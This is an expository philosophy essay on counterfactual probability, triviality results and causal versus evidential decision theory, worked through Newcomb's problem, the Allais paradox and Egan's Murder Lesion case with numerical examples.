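Edgington's solution is to update the earlier chances on later facts that affect the chance of the outcome, as long as those facts don't depend causally on the antecedent. The coin's landing heads doesn't depend on whether you bet, so we can take it into account. Bradley shows why she needs the restriction. Jim decides against ostrich futures, which do badly, and invests in housing, which makes him a lot of money. If we updated on his making a lot of money, we would conclude that he would have made a lot of money from ostrich futures.

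But Bradley also thinks the restriction excludes too much. If a coin was tossed and landed heads, we should accept "if it had been tossed, it would have landed heads". Edgington's rule doesn't let us take the result into account, because the result depends on the toss.

He proposes that we imagine an expert who reasons perfectly and knows, at each time, everything that anyone could know then. Our credence in "if A had been true, C would have been" should be our expectation of the expert's present conditional credence in C given A. Before coin B lands, the expert knows how it is biased but not how it will land, so her conditional credence is 0.9 or 0.1, and your expectation of it is 0.5. Once the coin has landed heads, her conditional credence is 1, and so is yours.

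Bradley's expert treats the two kinds of supposition alike. Jim rarely loses money, so we would take his buying ostrich futures as a sign that they are a good investment. The expert already knows the state of the market, so Jim's choice gives her no evidence about it. Her credence in an outcome on the supposition that he were to invest is therefore her ordinary conditional credence in that outcome, given that he invests.

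This is an attractive account of why the two kinds of supposition differ for us, but it is less successful as a way of avoiding causal judgments. Once Jim has chosen housing, the expert is certain that he didn't buy ostrich futures, so the ratio formula can't determine her credences given that he did. Bradley says that she works them out from how ostrich futures performed and ignores the money Jim made from housing. This is the right method, but to use it she has to know which facts depended on his choice, and that is the same causal information that Edgington's restriction requires.

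An agent who hasn't acted yet usually has no information about how later chance events will turn out, so Morgenbesser's problem doesn't arise for her. But suppose, as Elstein and Williams do, that a reliable oracle tells you that a fair coin now in the air will land heads. The chance that you win if you bet on heads is 0.5, but if you trust the oracle, it seems that your credence that you win if you bet on heads should be close to 1. They decide against making an exception to the rule for such cases, because we need the chances to test explanations even when we know what happened. They leave open what someone with such an oracle should do.

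### Triviality for counterfactuals

According to Bradley, Skyrms presented the rule as an account of how assertable conditionals are, because the triviality proofs had convinced him that conditionals don't have truth values. He therefore didn't claim that 0.5 is the probability that a conditional is true. Others apply the rule to the probability of a counterfactual, a conditional of the form "if A were true, C would be", and the result is now known as Skyrms's Thesis. Williams (2012), in *Counterfactual Triviality*, argues that the thesis is open to an argument like Lewis's.

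To see how such an argument works, we can replace the friend's credences with chances. Suppose that on Thursday there is a 0.5 chance that the student will sleep well that night. If she does, there will be a 0.8 chance that she studies on Friday; if she doesn't, the chance will be 0.2. So on Thursday the chance that she sleeps well, given that she studies, is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Now consider the conditional "if she were to study, she would have slept well".

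1. Take someone who is certain what Thursday's chances are. By Skyrms's Thesis, his credence in the counterfactual is 0.8. But if he knows the chances, his credence in any proposition should equal its chance. (Lewis called this the Principal Principle.) So on Thursday the counterfactual itself has a 0.8 chance of being true.
2. By Friday morning she has slept well or badly, and the chances have changed by conditionalizing on which it was. It is still a matter of chance whether she will study. If she slept well, the chance that she slept well given that she studies is now 1, so by the same reasoning the counterfactual has chance 1. If she slept badly, it has chance 0.
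3. Thursday's chance has to be the average of the chances it might become, which is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5.

So 0.8 = 0.5, which is a contradiction. As in the friend example, it comes from applying the thesis before and after an event that bears on the consequent, while the counterfactual expresses the same proposition both times.

One could index the counterfactual to a time, as Bacon indexes indicatives to evidence. A simpler reply to this version of the argument is that Thursday's chances are the wrong ones to use. In Bradley's statement of the thesis, the relevant chances are those at the time when it becomes settled whether A is true, or immediately before. By then the student has slept well or badly, so the conditional chance is 1 or 0, and on Thursday its expected value should be 0.5. This is the right answer, since studying on Friday can't improve her sleep on Thursday night.

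In *Probabilities of Counterfactuals Are Counterfactual Probabilities*, Santorio (2025) replaces the thesis itself. He thinks that its supporters confuse conditional chances with hypothetical ones, and that the probability of a counterfactual is the chance of its consequent on the *counterfactual supposition* of its antecedent. In the student example, Thursday's chance that she sleeps well, conditional on her studying, is 0.8, because studying would be a sign of having slept well. On the supposition of an intervention that makes her study, the chance is 0.5. If we use 0.5, Thursday's chance is the average of Friday's chances, and the contradiction disappears. But this principle relies on counterfactual supposition, so it can't also explain what counterfactual supposition is, though a causal model could.

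In *Counterfactual Triviality and Structural Causal Models*, Wu (2022) also uses causal models to answer Williams. Wu argues that two of the four premises of Williams's argument apply to different types of counterfactual. If so, the two premises refer to different quantities, and the argument fails.

A more general worry is whether credence on a subjunctive supposition can be credence in a counterfactual. Schwarz (2016), in *Subjunctive conditional probability*, reviews several triviality arguments against this idea and concludes that none succeeds. Lewis's theorem about imaging gives some support to this conclusion. When each world has a single closest A-world, the two credences match for every credence function, including any the agent could reach by learning. So the match can lead to a contradiction only together with some further claim about supposition, such as the claim that it always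 follows conditional chances.

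## How decision theories use conditional credences

The student supposes that she studies, and then that she doesn't, because she has to choose between the two. Most decision theories turn these suppositions into a choice in the same way. To find the value of an act, we multiply the value of each possible outcome by a weight and add up the results:

value of A = the sum, over each outcome O, of (weight of O for A) × (value of O).

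The agent should choose an act with the highest total. The theories disagree about where the weights come from.

We can compare them using the student who has credence 0.5 that she is diligent. Her chance of passing if she studies is 1 if she is diligent and 0.5 if she isn't. We also assume that her chance of passing without studying is 0.3 either way, which fits the exam table. Passing is worth 10 to her, and this time a free weekend is worth 5.

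The statistician Leonard Savage (1954) used unconditional credences. *Objects of Choice* (Schwarz 2020) explains that Savage treats an act as a function that assigns an outcome to each state of the world. The weight of an outcome is the agent's credence in the states where the act leads to it. If the student ignores the rule that states must be independent of acts and uses "pass" and "fail" as her states, passing has a weight of 0.6 whatever she does, and the expected utility of not studying is 5 higher than that of studying.

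Jeffrey's theory has no such requirement, because its weights are conditional credences, P(O|A). Studying is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and not studying is worth 0.3 × 10 + 5 = 8, so on this theory she should study. But studying gets such a high value partly because it is evidence that she is diligent, and studying for a weekend can't make her diligent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, a good decision aims at a good outcome rather than evidence of one.

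Causal decision theorists have proposed several ways to leave the evidence out:

- Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, follow a suggestion of Stalnaker's. The weight of O is the agent's credence in the act-counterfactual "if I were to do A, O would result".
- Lewis, in *Causal decision theory* (1981), starts from dependency hypotheses. As *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* explains, these are causally independent of the agent's choice and describe her influence over the things she cares about. The weight of O is the sum, over each hypothesis K, of P(K) × P(O|A and K).
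- Skyrms starts from the factors outside the agent's influence that affect the outcome. Together with an act, they determine a chance for each outcome, and the weight of O is her expectation of that chance.

In Lewis's version, the student has two dependency hypotheses, one on which she is diligent and one on which she isn't. The weight of passing if she studies is therefore 0.75, the number we got earlier by holding her diligence fixed. Skyrms's rule gives the same weight, with her diligence as the outside factor. So does Gibbard and Harper's, if her credence in "if I were to study, I would pass" is 0.75.

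| | Weight of passing if she studies | Value of studying | Value of not studying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savage, with "pass" and "fail" as states | 0.60 | 6 | 11 |
| Jeffrey | 0.90 | 9 | 8 |
| Gibbard and Harper, Lewis, Skyrms | 0.75 | 7.5 | 8 |

### Newcomb's problem

The best-known disagreement between evidential and causal decision theory is over Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the opaque box or both boxes. Yesterday a predictor put the million in the opaque box if she predicted that you would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. She is right 90 per cent of the time, whichever choice people make.

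For evidential decision theory, your choice is evidence about what she predicted:

- One box: 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 900,000.
- Both boxes: 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000.

So you should take one box. With a 99 per cent predictor, as in the version Kment discusses in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, the evidential values are 990,000 for one-boxing and 11,000 for two-boxing. With these prizes, one-boxing has the higher evidential value whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time.

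Causal decision theory uses the same credence m that the million is in the box to evaluate both acts, because your choice can't change what is already there. One-boxing is therefore worth 1,000,000m and two-boxing is worth 1,000,000m + 1,000. The value of m depends on what you expect to do. If you think you are equally likely to take one box or both, m is 0.5 and the acts are worth 500,000 and 501,000. If you are 90 per cent confident that you will take both, m is 0.18 and the acts are worth 180,000 and 181,000. Two-boxing is worth 1,000 more whatever m is, so you can tell that the theory recommends it without having a credence about what you will do. The student's case is harder, because the causal value of studying depends on how confident she is that she is diligent.

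Kment gives two arguments for taking both boxes. First, you get $1,000 more by taking both, whatever the opaque box contains. Second, if you could look inside the opaque box, you would take both whether you saw a million dollars or nothing. You know this in advance, so you should do now what you know you would do if you were better informed.

One argument for taking one box is that people who do so leave with $900,000 on average, while people who take both leave with $101,000. Causal decision theorists reply that most one-boxers had a million dollars in front of them and most two-boxers didn't. Each one-boxer would have left with $1,000 more by taking both. This reply explains why the averages differ, but it won't persuade someone who thinks you should choose based on the averages.

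### One credence function for each act

This leaves open whether the student needs credences in conditional propositions. Joyce (1999) described a general scheme that includes both evidential and causal decision theory. In *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, Elga (2021) calls theories that fit this scheme "suppositional". For each act A, the agent has a credence function P_A, which gives her credences on the supposition that she does A. P_A must obey the axioms of probability and give A a credence of 1. The value of A is the average value of the possible worlds, weighted by P_A.

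Conditionalizing on A gives Jeffrey's theory. For Lewis's, we conditionalize on A within each dependency hypothesis, then average the results, weighted by the agent's credences in those hypotheses. Joyce's version uses imaging. The scheme requires only that the student assign a probability to passing on the supposition that she studies, whether it is 0.9 or 0.75. It doesn't require a proposition that she believes to that degree, so Lewis's triviality proof doesn't undermine it.

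Gibbard and Harper's rule fits the scheme only if the student's credences in "if I were to study, I would pass" and "if I were to study, I would fail" add up to 1. Conditional excluded middle, the principle that one or the other must be true, ensures that they do. When we allowed some worlds to have ties for the closest world where she studies, her credences in these conditionals were 0.60 and 0.05, so the rule would leave out the remaining 0.35.

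Gallow's *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* gives an example in which this permits a sure loss. Suppose someone offers to flip a fair coin if you pay $100 for a ticket that pays $1 on heads. If you buy it, you will lose either $99 or $100. But nothing about the actual world seems to settle how the coin would land. On Lewis's account, the coin lands heads in some of the closest worlds where you buy the ticket and tails in others, so neither "I would lose $99" nor "I would lose $100" is true. If you are certain of this, you have credence 0 in both. The formula then gives buying the ticket a value of 0, the same as refusing, and so permits you to buy it.

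The missing weight also makes the advice depend on where we set zero, which shouldn't affect a decision. If you have $1,000 and we measure your total wealth instead of your gains and losses, refusing is worth 1,000 and the bet is still worth 0, so refusing comes out better under the formula.

On Stalnaker's defence of conditional excluded middle, "either it would land heads or it would land tails" can be true although neither half is determinately true. This doesn't help here because, as Gallow points out, the formula requires a particular outcome for each act, the one that would result from it.

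Lewis solves this by putting the chance inside the conditional. "If you were to take the bet, the chance of heads would be 0.5" can be true even if there is no fact about how the coin would land. The bet is then worth 0.5 × (−99) + 0.5 × (−100) = −99.5. Lewis had misgivings about assuming that there is always a fact about what the chances would be, because this is a special case of conditional excluded middle. Joyce doesn't assume it. Suppose your credence is 0.6 that the chance of heads would be 0.5, and 0.4 that there is no fact about what that chance would be. Joyce requires only that your credence in heads, on the supposition that you take the bet, be between 0.3 and 0.7.

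Gallow argues that conditionals are nevertheless central to all these theories. Lewis's dependency hypotheses are made up of conditionals about chances, and Joyce interprets P_A as the agent's view of how likely things would be if she did A. Even Skyrms accepted Gibbard and Harper's rule, given his own analysis of the conditionals in it. But he began with causal factors and chances and used them to explain the conditionals. An agent who follows his rule can therefore calculate the weights without having a credence in any conditional.

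He had good reason to work in that order, because ordinary conditionals are ambiguous. McNamara's *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* illustrates this with an example from Frank Jackson. Fred stands on the edge of a roof, then steps down. One person says that he would have died if he had jumped. Another replies that Fred isn't suicidal and would have jumped only if there had been a net, so he would have lived. Each seems to be right in context. The second speaker is backtracking, or supposing a different past to explain how the antecedent came about.

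A conditional read as backtracking is no use for making decisions. In a case from *An argument against some causal decision theories*, you would like to go for a walk, but only if it isn't raining, and it is raining heavily. On a backtracking reading, if you were to go, the rain would have stopped. If you use your credence in that conditional in Gibbard and Harper's formula, going for a walk gets the higher expected utility, even though it is raining. So we have to specify a reading that holds the weather fixed, and to do that we must already judge that the weather doesn't depend on whether you go.

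### Two bets about the laws of nature

Elga proves that in two cases the suppositional scheme can't give the answers most causal decision theorists want, even though the scheme seems too general to be wrong. In both cases, you choose whether to raise your hand. Let D be the proposition that certain deterministic laws hold, and suppose your credence in D is above 0.5. Let H be the proposition that the state of the world at the start of 1900, combined with those laws, entails that you raise your hand. You are certain that you can't influence whether D or H is true.

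In the first case, raising your hand counts as endorsing D, keeping it down counts as denying D, and you care only about being right. You should raise your hand. In the second case, you strongly want H to be true and very slightly prefer not to raise your hand. This is like Newcomb's problem, with H in place of the million. A causal decision theorist will say you should keep your hand down.

Now take any credences on the supposition that you raise your hand, and any on the supposition that you don't.

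1. If D is true and you raise your hand, H is true. So on the supposition that you raise it, your credence in D is no higher than your credence in H.
2. Keeping your hand down is right in the second case, however much H matters to you, only if H is no more likely on the supposition that you raise your hand than on the supposition that you don't.
3. If H is true and you don't raise your hand, D is false. So on the supposition that you don't raise it, your credence in H is no higher than your credence that D is false.
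4. From these three steps, your credence in D if you raise your hand is no higher than your credence that D is false if you don't. But raising your hand is right in the first case only if it is higher.

The proof doesn't use conditional propositions, so a theory can't avoid the result by choosing a better conditional. Kment responds by mixing the two theories. You evaluate an act evidentially assuming that facts you can't affect determine what you do, evaluate it causally assuming the opposite, and average the two values, weighted by your credences in those assumptions. McNamara keeps Gibbard and Harper's formula but lets context affect which worlds count as most similar, and argues that this gives the right answers in two related cases of Arif Ahmed's. Although few real choices depend on the laws of nature, the proof shows that we can't always follow the instruction to hold fixed whatever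 we can't influence.

### Caring about what would have happened

So far conditionals have mattered only for the weights, but there may be a better case for including them among the things that an agent values. Suppose that studying raises the student's chance of passing from 0.3 to 0.9. Passing is worth 10, but if she studies and would have passed anyway, she has wasted her weekend, which subtracts 5. To evaluate studying, she needs to know how likely it is that she would pass either way. Given the chances of 0.9 and 0.3, that probability could be anything from 0.2 to 0.3, so studying is worth between 7.5 and 8. If not studying is worth 7.75, her decision depends on her credence that she would pass either way, which neither supposition gives her on its own.

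The suppositional scheme can still handle this, but its possible worlds have to settle whether she would have passed anyway. In Bradley's multidimensional semantics they do, because each point includes a world for each supposition. Jeffrey's theory assigns every proposition a desirability, which is the average value of the worlds where it is true, weighted by their credence given that proposition. If conditionals are propositions, they have desirabilities too, and the student can prefer that "I would have passed anyway" be false. Replacing the conditional with a feeling of regret would not always work, because she may care whether she wasted the weekend even if she will never find out.

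Values like these also bear on the Allais paradox, a well-known problem for expected utility. People choose between these prospects, first between A and B, then between C and D:

| | $5 million | $1 million | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| C | 0 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| D | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 |

Many people prefer A to B and D to C. If each prize has a single value, nobody with both preferences can be maximizing expected utility, because A differs from B by as much as C differs from D. For example, if the three prizes are worth 1.5, 1 and 0, then A is worth 1 and B is worth 1.04, while C is worth 0.11 and D is worth 0.15. But getting nothing may be worse when you could have had a million for certain. If that outcome is worth −5, B falls to 0.99, which is less than A. D stays at 0.15, because C was not certain to pay, so someone with both preferences can now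 be maximizing expected utility.

*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) gives axioms for values that depend on the outcomes of acts not taken, and uses them to resolve the paradox. It also identifies the special case where the agent doesn't need credences about combinations of outcomes, which is when the value is a sum of separate terms for each act's outcome. The student's value isn't such a sum, because she minds passing anyway only if she has studied. In the sceptical post that introduced the paper on a Columbia University statistics blog, the writer said that the decision-theoretic concept of regret had never made sense to him. If he is right, an agent can do without these conditionals as well. But it is hard to see why caring about what would have happened should be irrational when people may care about almost anything else.

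Bets give us another use for conditional propositions, because whether you should take a bet on Ginger's coin can depend on how the bet is settled. Suppose that half of her coins have two heads and half have two tails. She picks one at random and flips it with probability 0.8 if it has two heads and 0.2 if it has two tails. For $0.60 you can buy a ticket that pays $1 if the coin lands heads if she flips it. If the bet is called off when she doesn't flip, you should buy, because your credence in heads given a flip is 0.8. If someone will instead inspect an unflipped coin to see how it would have landed, the ticket is worth $0.50 and you should refuse. Under this second rule, the ticket pays exactly when a conditional proposition is true, so to price it you need a credence in that proposition.

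### Which "if" sentences guide a choice

Gibbard and Harper thought that someone making a serious decision should ask what would happen if she were to perform each act. But people usually give advice using indicative conditionals, as the driver's adviser did. Krzyżanowska (2020), in *Deliberationally Useless Conditionals*, calls these "conditionals of deliberation". In the basic kind, the agent can directly influence whether the antecedent is true, and she may care whether the consequent is true.

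Some of these conditionals are very bad advice. A friend who has seen Charlie at a Maserati dealership says, "If Charlie buys a Maserati, he'll be able to afford a five-star hotel." As with the Rolex, buying the car would be a sign that he is rich but would make him poorer.

The standard example is Gibbard's riverboat card game. *The material conditional is sufficient to model deliberation* (Bonanno 2020) uses a version with three cards, numbered 1 to 3. Pete and Gus draw one each. Pete can quit and keep $1,000, or play, doubling his money if he has the higher card and losing it all if he doesn't. Zack sees that Gus has the 2. He knows that Pete wouldn't play with the 1, which is certain to lose, so he says, "If Pete plays, he'll win." Jack sees that Pete has the 1 and says, "If Pete plays, he'll lose." Neither has made a mistake, and Gibbard concluded that such conditionals have no truth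 conditions.

Only Jack's sentence would help Pete. Zack's conditional credence that Pete wins, given that he plays, is 1. But if Zack thinks Pete is equally likely to have the 1 or the 3, his credence that Pete wins, on the subjunctive supposition that Pete plays, is 0.5. Zack's sentence is misleading as advice because it reports the conditional credence.

Krzyżanowska discusses Keith DeRose's influential view (2010) that the conditionals of deliberation are indicatives, including those with "were" in them. DeRose also thinks that an indicative is useless to a deliberating agent if it rests on backtracking. Zack's indicative does, because he reasons from Pete's playing back to the card that would have led Pete to play. In a reply to a critic, DeRose (2012) adds that the literal content of "if the house were not to be painted, it would soon look quite shabby" differs from that of "if the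 house is not painted, it will soon look quite shabby" in ways that matter for deliberation.

Krzyżanowska agrees that indicatives can guide choices but rejects the test. "If Malcolm wants a well-paid job, he should study law" is useful, she argues, although a speaker may reach it by reasoning back from the job to what would lead to it. This objection seems weak, since the speaker is working out what studying law would cause. She also argues that useful conditionals needn't be causal. "If you get a Golden Retriever, it will be a friendly dog" is good advice, even though buying the dog doesn't make it friendly. But buying it does cause you to have a friendly dog, which is what you wanted, so a causal decision theorist can explain why the advice is good. Krzyżanowska suggests looking instead at the kind of inference that connects the antecedent to the consequent.

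Bonanno also thinks that the conditionals of deliberation are indicatives, and argues that we can model them with the material conditional. A man in a hotel shower in Italy believes that the tap marked "c" is cold, so he believes "if I turn on the left tap, I'll get hot water". For Bonanno, this means that in every world the man considers possible, either he doesn't turn on the left tap or he gets hot water. This belief would be useless if he were certain that he wouldn't turn on the left tap. Bonanno therefore assumes that a deliberating agent considers every available act possible. Given that assumption, the man considers some worlds possible in which he turns on the left tap, and he gets hot water in all of them.

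We saw earlier that the material conditional gives the wrong numbers for uncertain beliefs, such as 0.55 for "if I study, I'll fail". Bonanno avoids this by assigning no probability to conditionals. Like Levi and Spohn, he gives the agent no credences about her own acts. She has credences only about her environment, which together with her act determines the outcome. For each act, the weight of an outcome is her credence that she is in an environment where the act produces it. For example, suppose she has credence 0.7 that she has a gene that makes smoking cause cancer, and smoking is harmless without the gene. Then cancer has a weight of 0.7 if she smokes and 0 if she doesn't.

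This is Savage's rule, and it depends very little on the material conditional. It depends mostly on a further assumption, that the agent's credences about her environment are the same conditional on each act. In Newcomb's problem, this assumption makes two-boxing better by 1,000, as in causal decision theory, because it rules out treating the choice as evidence about the box. Bonanno defends the assumption by saying that an agent who is really choosing must regard her choice as free. But the student can think both that she is free to study and that diligent people are more likely to study. Her credence that she is diligent is then 0.8 given that she studies and 0.2 given that she doesn't. Bonanno's model excludes her, although the difference between giving passing a weight of 0.9 and a weight of 0.75 matters for agents like her.

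## What changes when the agent learns what she is doing

With a free weekend worth 5 to the student, causal decision theory valued studying at 7.5 and not studying at 8. The 7.5 depends on her credence that she is diligent, which is 0.5 while she is undecided. Suppose she studies anyway. Once she is certain that she is studying, her credence that she is diligent is 0.8, so passing has a weight of 0.9 and studying is worth 9. By the same rule, then, studying is the worse option before she starts and the better one once she has started.

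Studying teaches the agent something about herself, and she can foresee this while she deliberates. She could evaluate her options with the credences she has now, those she will have once she has acted, or those she reaches in between.

### Murder Lesion

Andy Egan published the best-known case of this kind in 2007, as a counterexample to causal decision theory. In Fusco's version, Mary is deciding whether to shoot Alfred, a loathsome dictator. She wants to shoot if she will hit him, but not if she will miss. She has good evidence that a brain lesion gives people murderous tendencies and makes them bad shots. At the moment she is fairly confident that her aim is good, and she doesn't expect to shoot.

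Joyce (2009) assigns numbers to this case in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*. For Mary, hitting Alfred is worth 10, missing him is worth −10 because he would have her tortured, and not shooting is worth 0. She is a random member of a population in which 30 per cent have the lesion. Of those with the lesion, 70 per cent shoot, and they always miss. Of those without it, 10 per cent shoot, and they always hit.

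| | Shoot | Refrain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| No lesion | 0.07 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Total | 0.28 | 0.72 | 1.00 |

So P(lesion|shoot) = 0.21/0.28 = 0.75, and P(lesion|refrain) = 0.09/0.72 = 0.125.

Shooting can't give Mary the lesion, so causal decision theory uses her present credence that she has it:

value of shooting = 10 × P(no lesion) − 10 × P(lesion) = 10 − 20P(lesion).

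With the credences in the table, shooting is worth 10 − 6 = 4. Suppose Mary thinks she is a little less likely to shoot than most people, and has a credence of 0.2 that she will. Her credence in the lesion is then 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.25, and shooting is worth 5. But if she shoots, her credence in the lesion will be 0.75, and by the same formula shooting will be worth −5.

Egan thinks it is clear that Mary should not shoot. According to Fusco, Egan takes causal decision theory to hold fixed the agent's initial views about what causes what, and thinks she should instead use the views she will have after acting. Egan's rule therefore weights each outcome by her credence in the act-counterfactual *conditional on the act*. Mary's credence in "if I were to shoot, I would hit" is 0.75 now, but only 0.25 conditional on shooting, so the rule values shooting at −5.

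There is a good argument for this rule. We normally regard our later credences as better informed than our present ones because we expect to learn things in the meantime. Mary will learn whether she shoots. If she plans to conditionalize, she already knows what she will then think of her aim, and it seems odd to ignore this when choosing.

### The collapse lemma

Egan agrees with causal decision theorists that you should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so he wants a rule that differs from both of the usual theories. A result that Gibbard and Harper proved in 1978, which Fusco calls the collapse lemma, makes this difficult. It assumes conditional excluded middle and modus ponens, which lets us infer S from A and "if A were true, S would be".

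1. Suppose A is true, and so is the act-counterfactual "if I were to do A, S would result". Then S is true, by modus ponens.
2. Suppose A is true but the act-counterfactual is false. By conditional excluded middle, "if I were to do A, S would not result" is true. So S is false, again by modus ponens.
3. So in every world where A is true, the act-counterfactual is true exactly when S is.
4. The worlds where A and the act-counterfactual are both true are therefore the worlds where A and S are both true. So P(act-counterfactual|A) = P(A and S)/P(A) = P(S|A).

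Egan's weights are therefore ordinary conditional credences, and his rule always gives the same advice as evidential decision theory, so he can't use it both to advise Mary not to shoot and to recommend taking both boxes.

Rejecting conditional excluded middle, as Lewis did, is not enough to avoid this. The last step uses only line 3, which also follows if every world where A is true is its own single closest A-world. Lewis accepted that assumption, although Fusco notes that some philosophers don't.

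She also extends the lemma to Lewis's version of the rule, which uses conditionals about chances. Suppose that people with the lesion have a 0.1 chance of hitting when they shoot and everyone else has a 0.9 chance. Mary's credence that she has the lesion is 0.25, so her expectation of the chance that she would hit if she shot is 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.7. Her credence that she has the lesion, conditional on her shooting, is 0.75. In worlds where she shoots, "if I were to shoot, the chance of hitting would be 0.1" is true exactly when the chance is 0.1. So the expectation conditional on her shooting is 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.3, which is her conditional credence that she hits given that she shoots.

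This version needs only a weak form of conditional excluded middle, namely that either the chance would have a given value if she shot, or it would have some other value. Fusco finds this more plausible than the original. But this version also requires each world to have its own chances. Lewis accepted that, but Fusco says it is unusual in Bayesian models.

Fusco considers two replies that a causal decision theorist could make to Egan. One is to accept the lemma and use it against him. Mary seemed to have three different credences to choose between: her credence in hitting given that she shoots, her credence in the act-counterfactual, and the credence she would have in the act-counterfactual after shooting. The lemma shows that the first and third are the same. So Egan's appeal to later credences is the evidential reasoning that causal decision theorists already reject in Newcomb's problem.

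This is a fair reply to Egan's rule, but it doesn't explain why shooting seems such a bad idea. A causal decision theorist who says nothing more still seems committed to telling Mary to shoot.

Fusco prefers the other reply, though she doesn't fully defend it, which is that agents shouldn't update act-counterfactuals by conditionalization. We saw that learning "she might pass" can't work by conditionalization, and Fusco thinks the same may be true of conditionals about chances. She proposes a special rule for these. If an agent is certain that A would give S a chance of x, and she does A, her new credence in S should be x. If the agent is uncertain what the chance would be, her new credence should be her earlier expectation of it.

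The rule also changes credences in ordinary propositions, which is a problem. In the version with chances, Mary's expectation before she shoots is 0.7. After she fires, but before she sees the result, the rule requires her to be 70 per cent confident that she has hit Alfred. But only 30 per cent of the people who shoot hit him. An onlooker who knew the statistics and saw her fire would have a credence of 0.3. Mary knows the same things, so it is hard to see why she should be so much more confident. We could change the rule to use her expectation after shooting, but that expectation is 0.3, so Egan's argument would apply again.

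### Recalculating while deliberating

Joyce denies that causal decision theory implies that Mary should shoot. In his view, the theory specifies how she should evaluate each act at a given time. He thinks she should act on an evaluation only if it also takes into account all her evidence about what her acts would cause and is compatible with her being confident that she will do what is best.

Mary's evaluation fails on both counts when her act credence is 0.2. She can see that shooting looks better, but she has not yet taken into account that this is evidence that she will shoot, and so evidence that she has the lesion. She also thinks that shooting is best but is 80 per cent confident that she won't do it.

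So she should recalculate. Let a be her act credence for shooting, and suppose that her credences conditional on her acts stay fixed, as in Jeffrey conditioning. Then

P(lesion) = 0.75a + 0.125(1 − a) = 0.125 + 0.625a,

and shooting is worth 10 − 20(0.125 + 0.625a) = 7.5 − 12.5a.

| Credence that she shoots | Credence in the lesion | Value of shooting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.125 | 7.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 5 |
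| 0.4 | 0.375 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.625 | −2.5 |
| 1 | 0.75 | −5 |

Refraining is always worth 0, so the two acts are equally good when 7.5 − 12.5a = 0, which gives a = 0.6. When a is below 0.6, shooting looks better and Mary becomes more inclined to do it, and when a is above 0.6, she becomes less inclined.

Skyrms's 1990 book on rational deliberation describes several ways for her to get there. At each step she works out the average value of her acts, weighted by her act credences. She then raises her credence in acts that are better than the average and lowers it in acts that are worse. One rule multiplies each act credence by the act's value divided by the average. This works only with positive values, so we add 20 to all of Mary's. At a = 0.2, shooting is worth 25, refraining is worth 20, and the average is 21, so her new act credence is 0.2 × 25/21, or about 0.24. The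 next two steps take it to 0.28 and 0.32, and it keeps approaching 0.6.

An act credence of 0.6 doesn't mean that Mary should use a random device that makes her shoot with probability 0.6. Joyce explains that such a device wouldn't help, because using it is no evidence about the lesion if people with and without the lesion are equally likely to use it. With a credence of 0.3 in the lesion, shooting is worth 4 and using the device is worth 2.4, so she would rather just shoot.

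Instead, he thinks Mary's final act credences measure how strongly she is motivated towards each act. Since neither act is now better than the other, she may do either. He sums this up by saying that decision theory evaluates states of mind, not actions. Fusco reports that the philosopher Frank Arntzenius holds a similar view, on which decision theory recommends only a state of credence, which may be divided between several acts.

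### Objections to the resting point

Many people think that Mary would be wrong to shoot, not just that she shouldn't be sure about it. Joyce's theory permits her to shoot, but she will regret it if she does, because once she is certain that she is shooting, the value of shooting is −5. She will also regret not shooting, because her credence that she has the lesion then falls to 0.125 and shooting would have been worth 7.5.

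An act is *ratifiable* if it still has the highest causal expected utility supposing the agent has finally decided to do it. Neither of Mary's acts is ratifiable. Joyce therefore rejects the principle that it is always irrational to choose something you know you will regret, since it would rule out everything Mary can do. A weaker principle forbids such a choice only if the agent has an alternative she wouldn't regret, and Mary doesn't violate that.

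This is a good answer to the complaint about regret, but the acts still differ in another way. She will probably be tortured if she shoots, whereas if she refrains she will regret missing a chance to do better than 0. Egan's critics may have to say that this difference, which most people notice first, is irrelevant to what it is rational for her to do.

It is also unclear where she should stop. We assumed that her credences in the lesion given her acts stay at 0.75 and 0.125. She could instead keep her credences in her acts given the lesion, or its absence, at 0.7 and 0.1. Then

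a = 0.7 × P(lesion) + 0.1 × P(no lesion).

The two acts are again equally good when her credence in the lesion is 0.5, but now a = 0.4.

| | At the start | Lesion given act fixed | Act given lesion fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(shoot) | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| P(lesion) | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| P(lesion\|shoot) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| P(lesion\|refrain) | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| P(shoot\|lesion) | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
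| P(shoot\|no lesion) | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

Joyce connects the two methods with views about free will. On the method that leads to 0.6, Mary decides that she is more likely to shoot than other people are, whether or not she has the lesion. On the method that leads to 0.4, she thinks she is no more likely to shoot than anyone else, and that without the lesion her chance of shooting is still only 10 per cent. Joyce prefers the second method but admits that he has no principled argument against the first. The choice matters because at 0.4 she leans towards refraining, which is his answer to Egan, but at 0.6 towards shooting.

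Both methods also have a problem with the statistics. Joyce describes the 30 per cent as the rate of the lesion among people who know all the facts of the case, and who could therefore all reason as Mary does. If they did, each would end up with a credence of 0.5 in having the lesion, although only 30 per cent of them have it. Reasoning that everyone in the group shares can't be evidence that a particular member has the lesion. Joyce could reply that some people stop deliberating sooner than others, and that the lesion affects how far they get. But Mary would then need to know how the lesion affects this, and she can't work that out from the numbers in the case.

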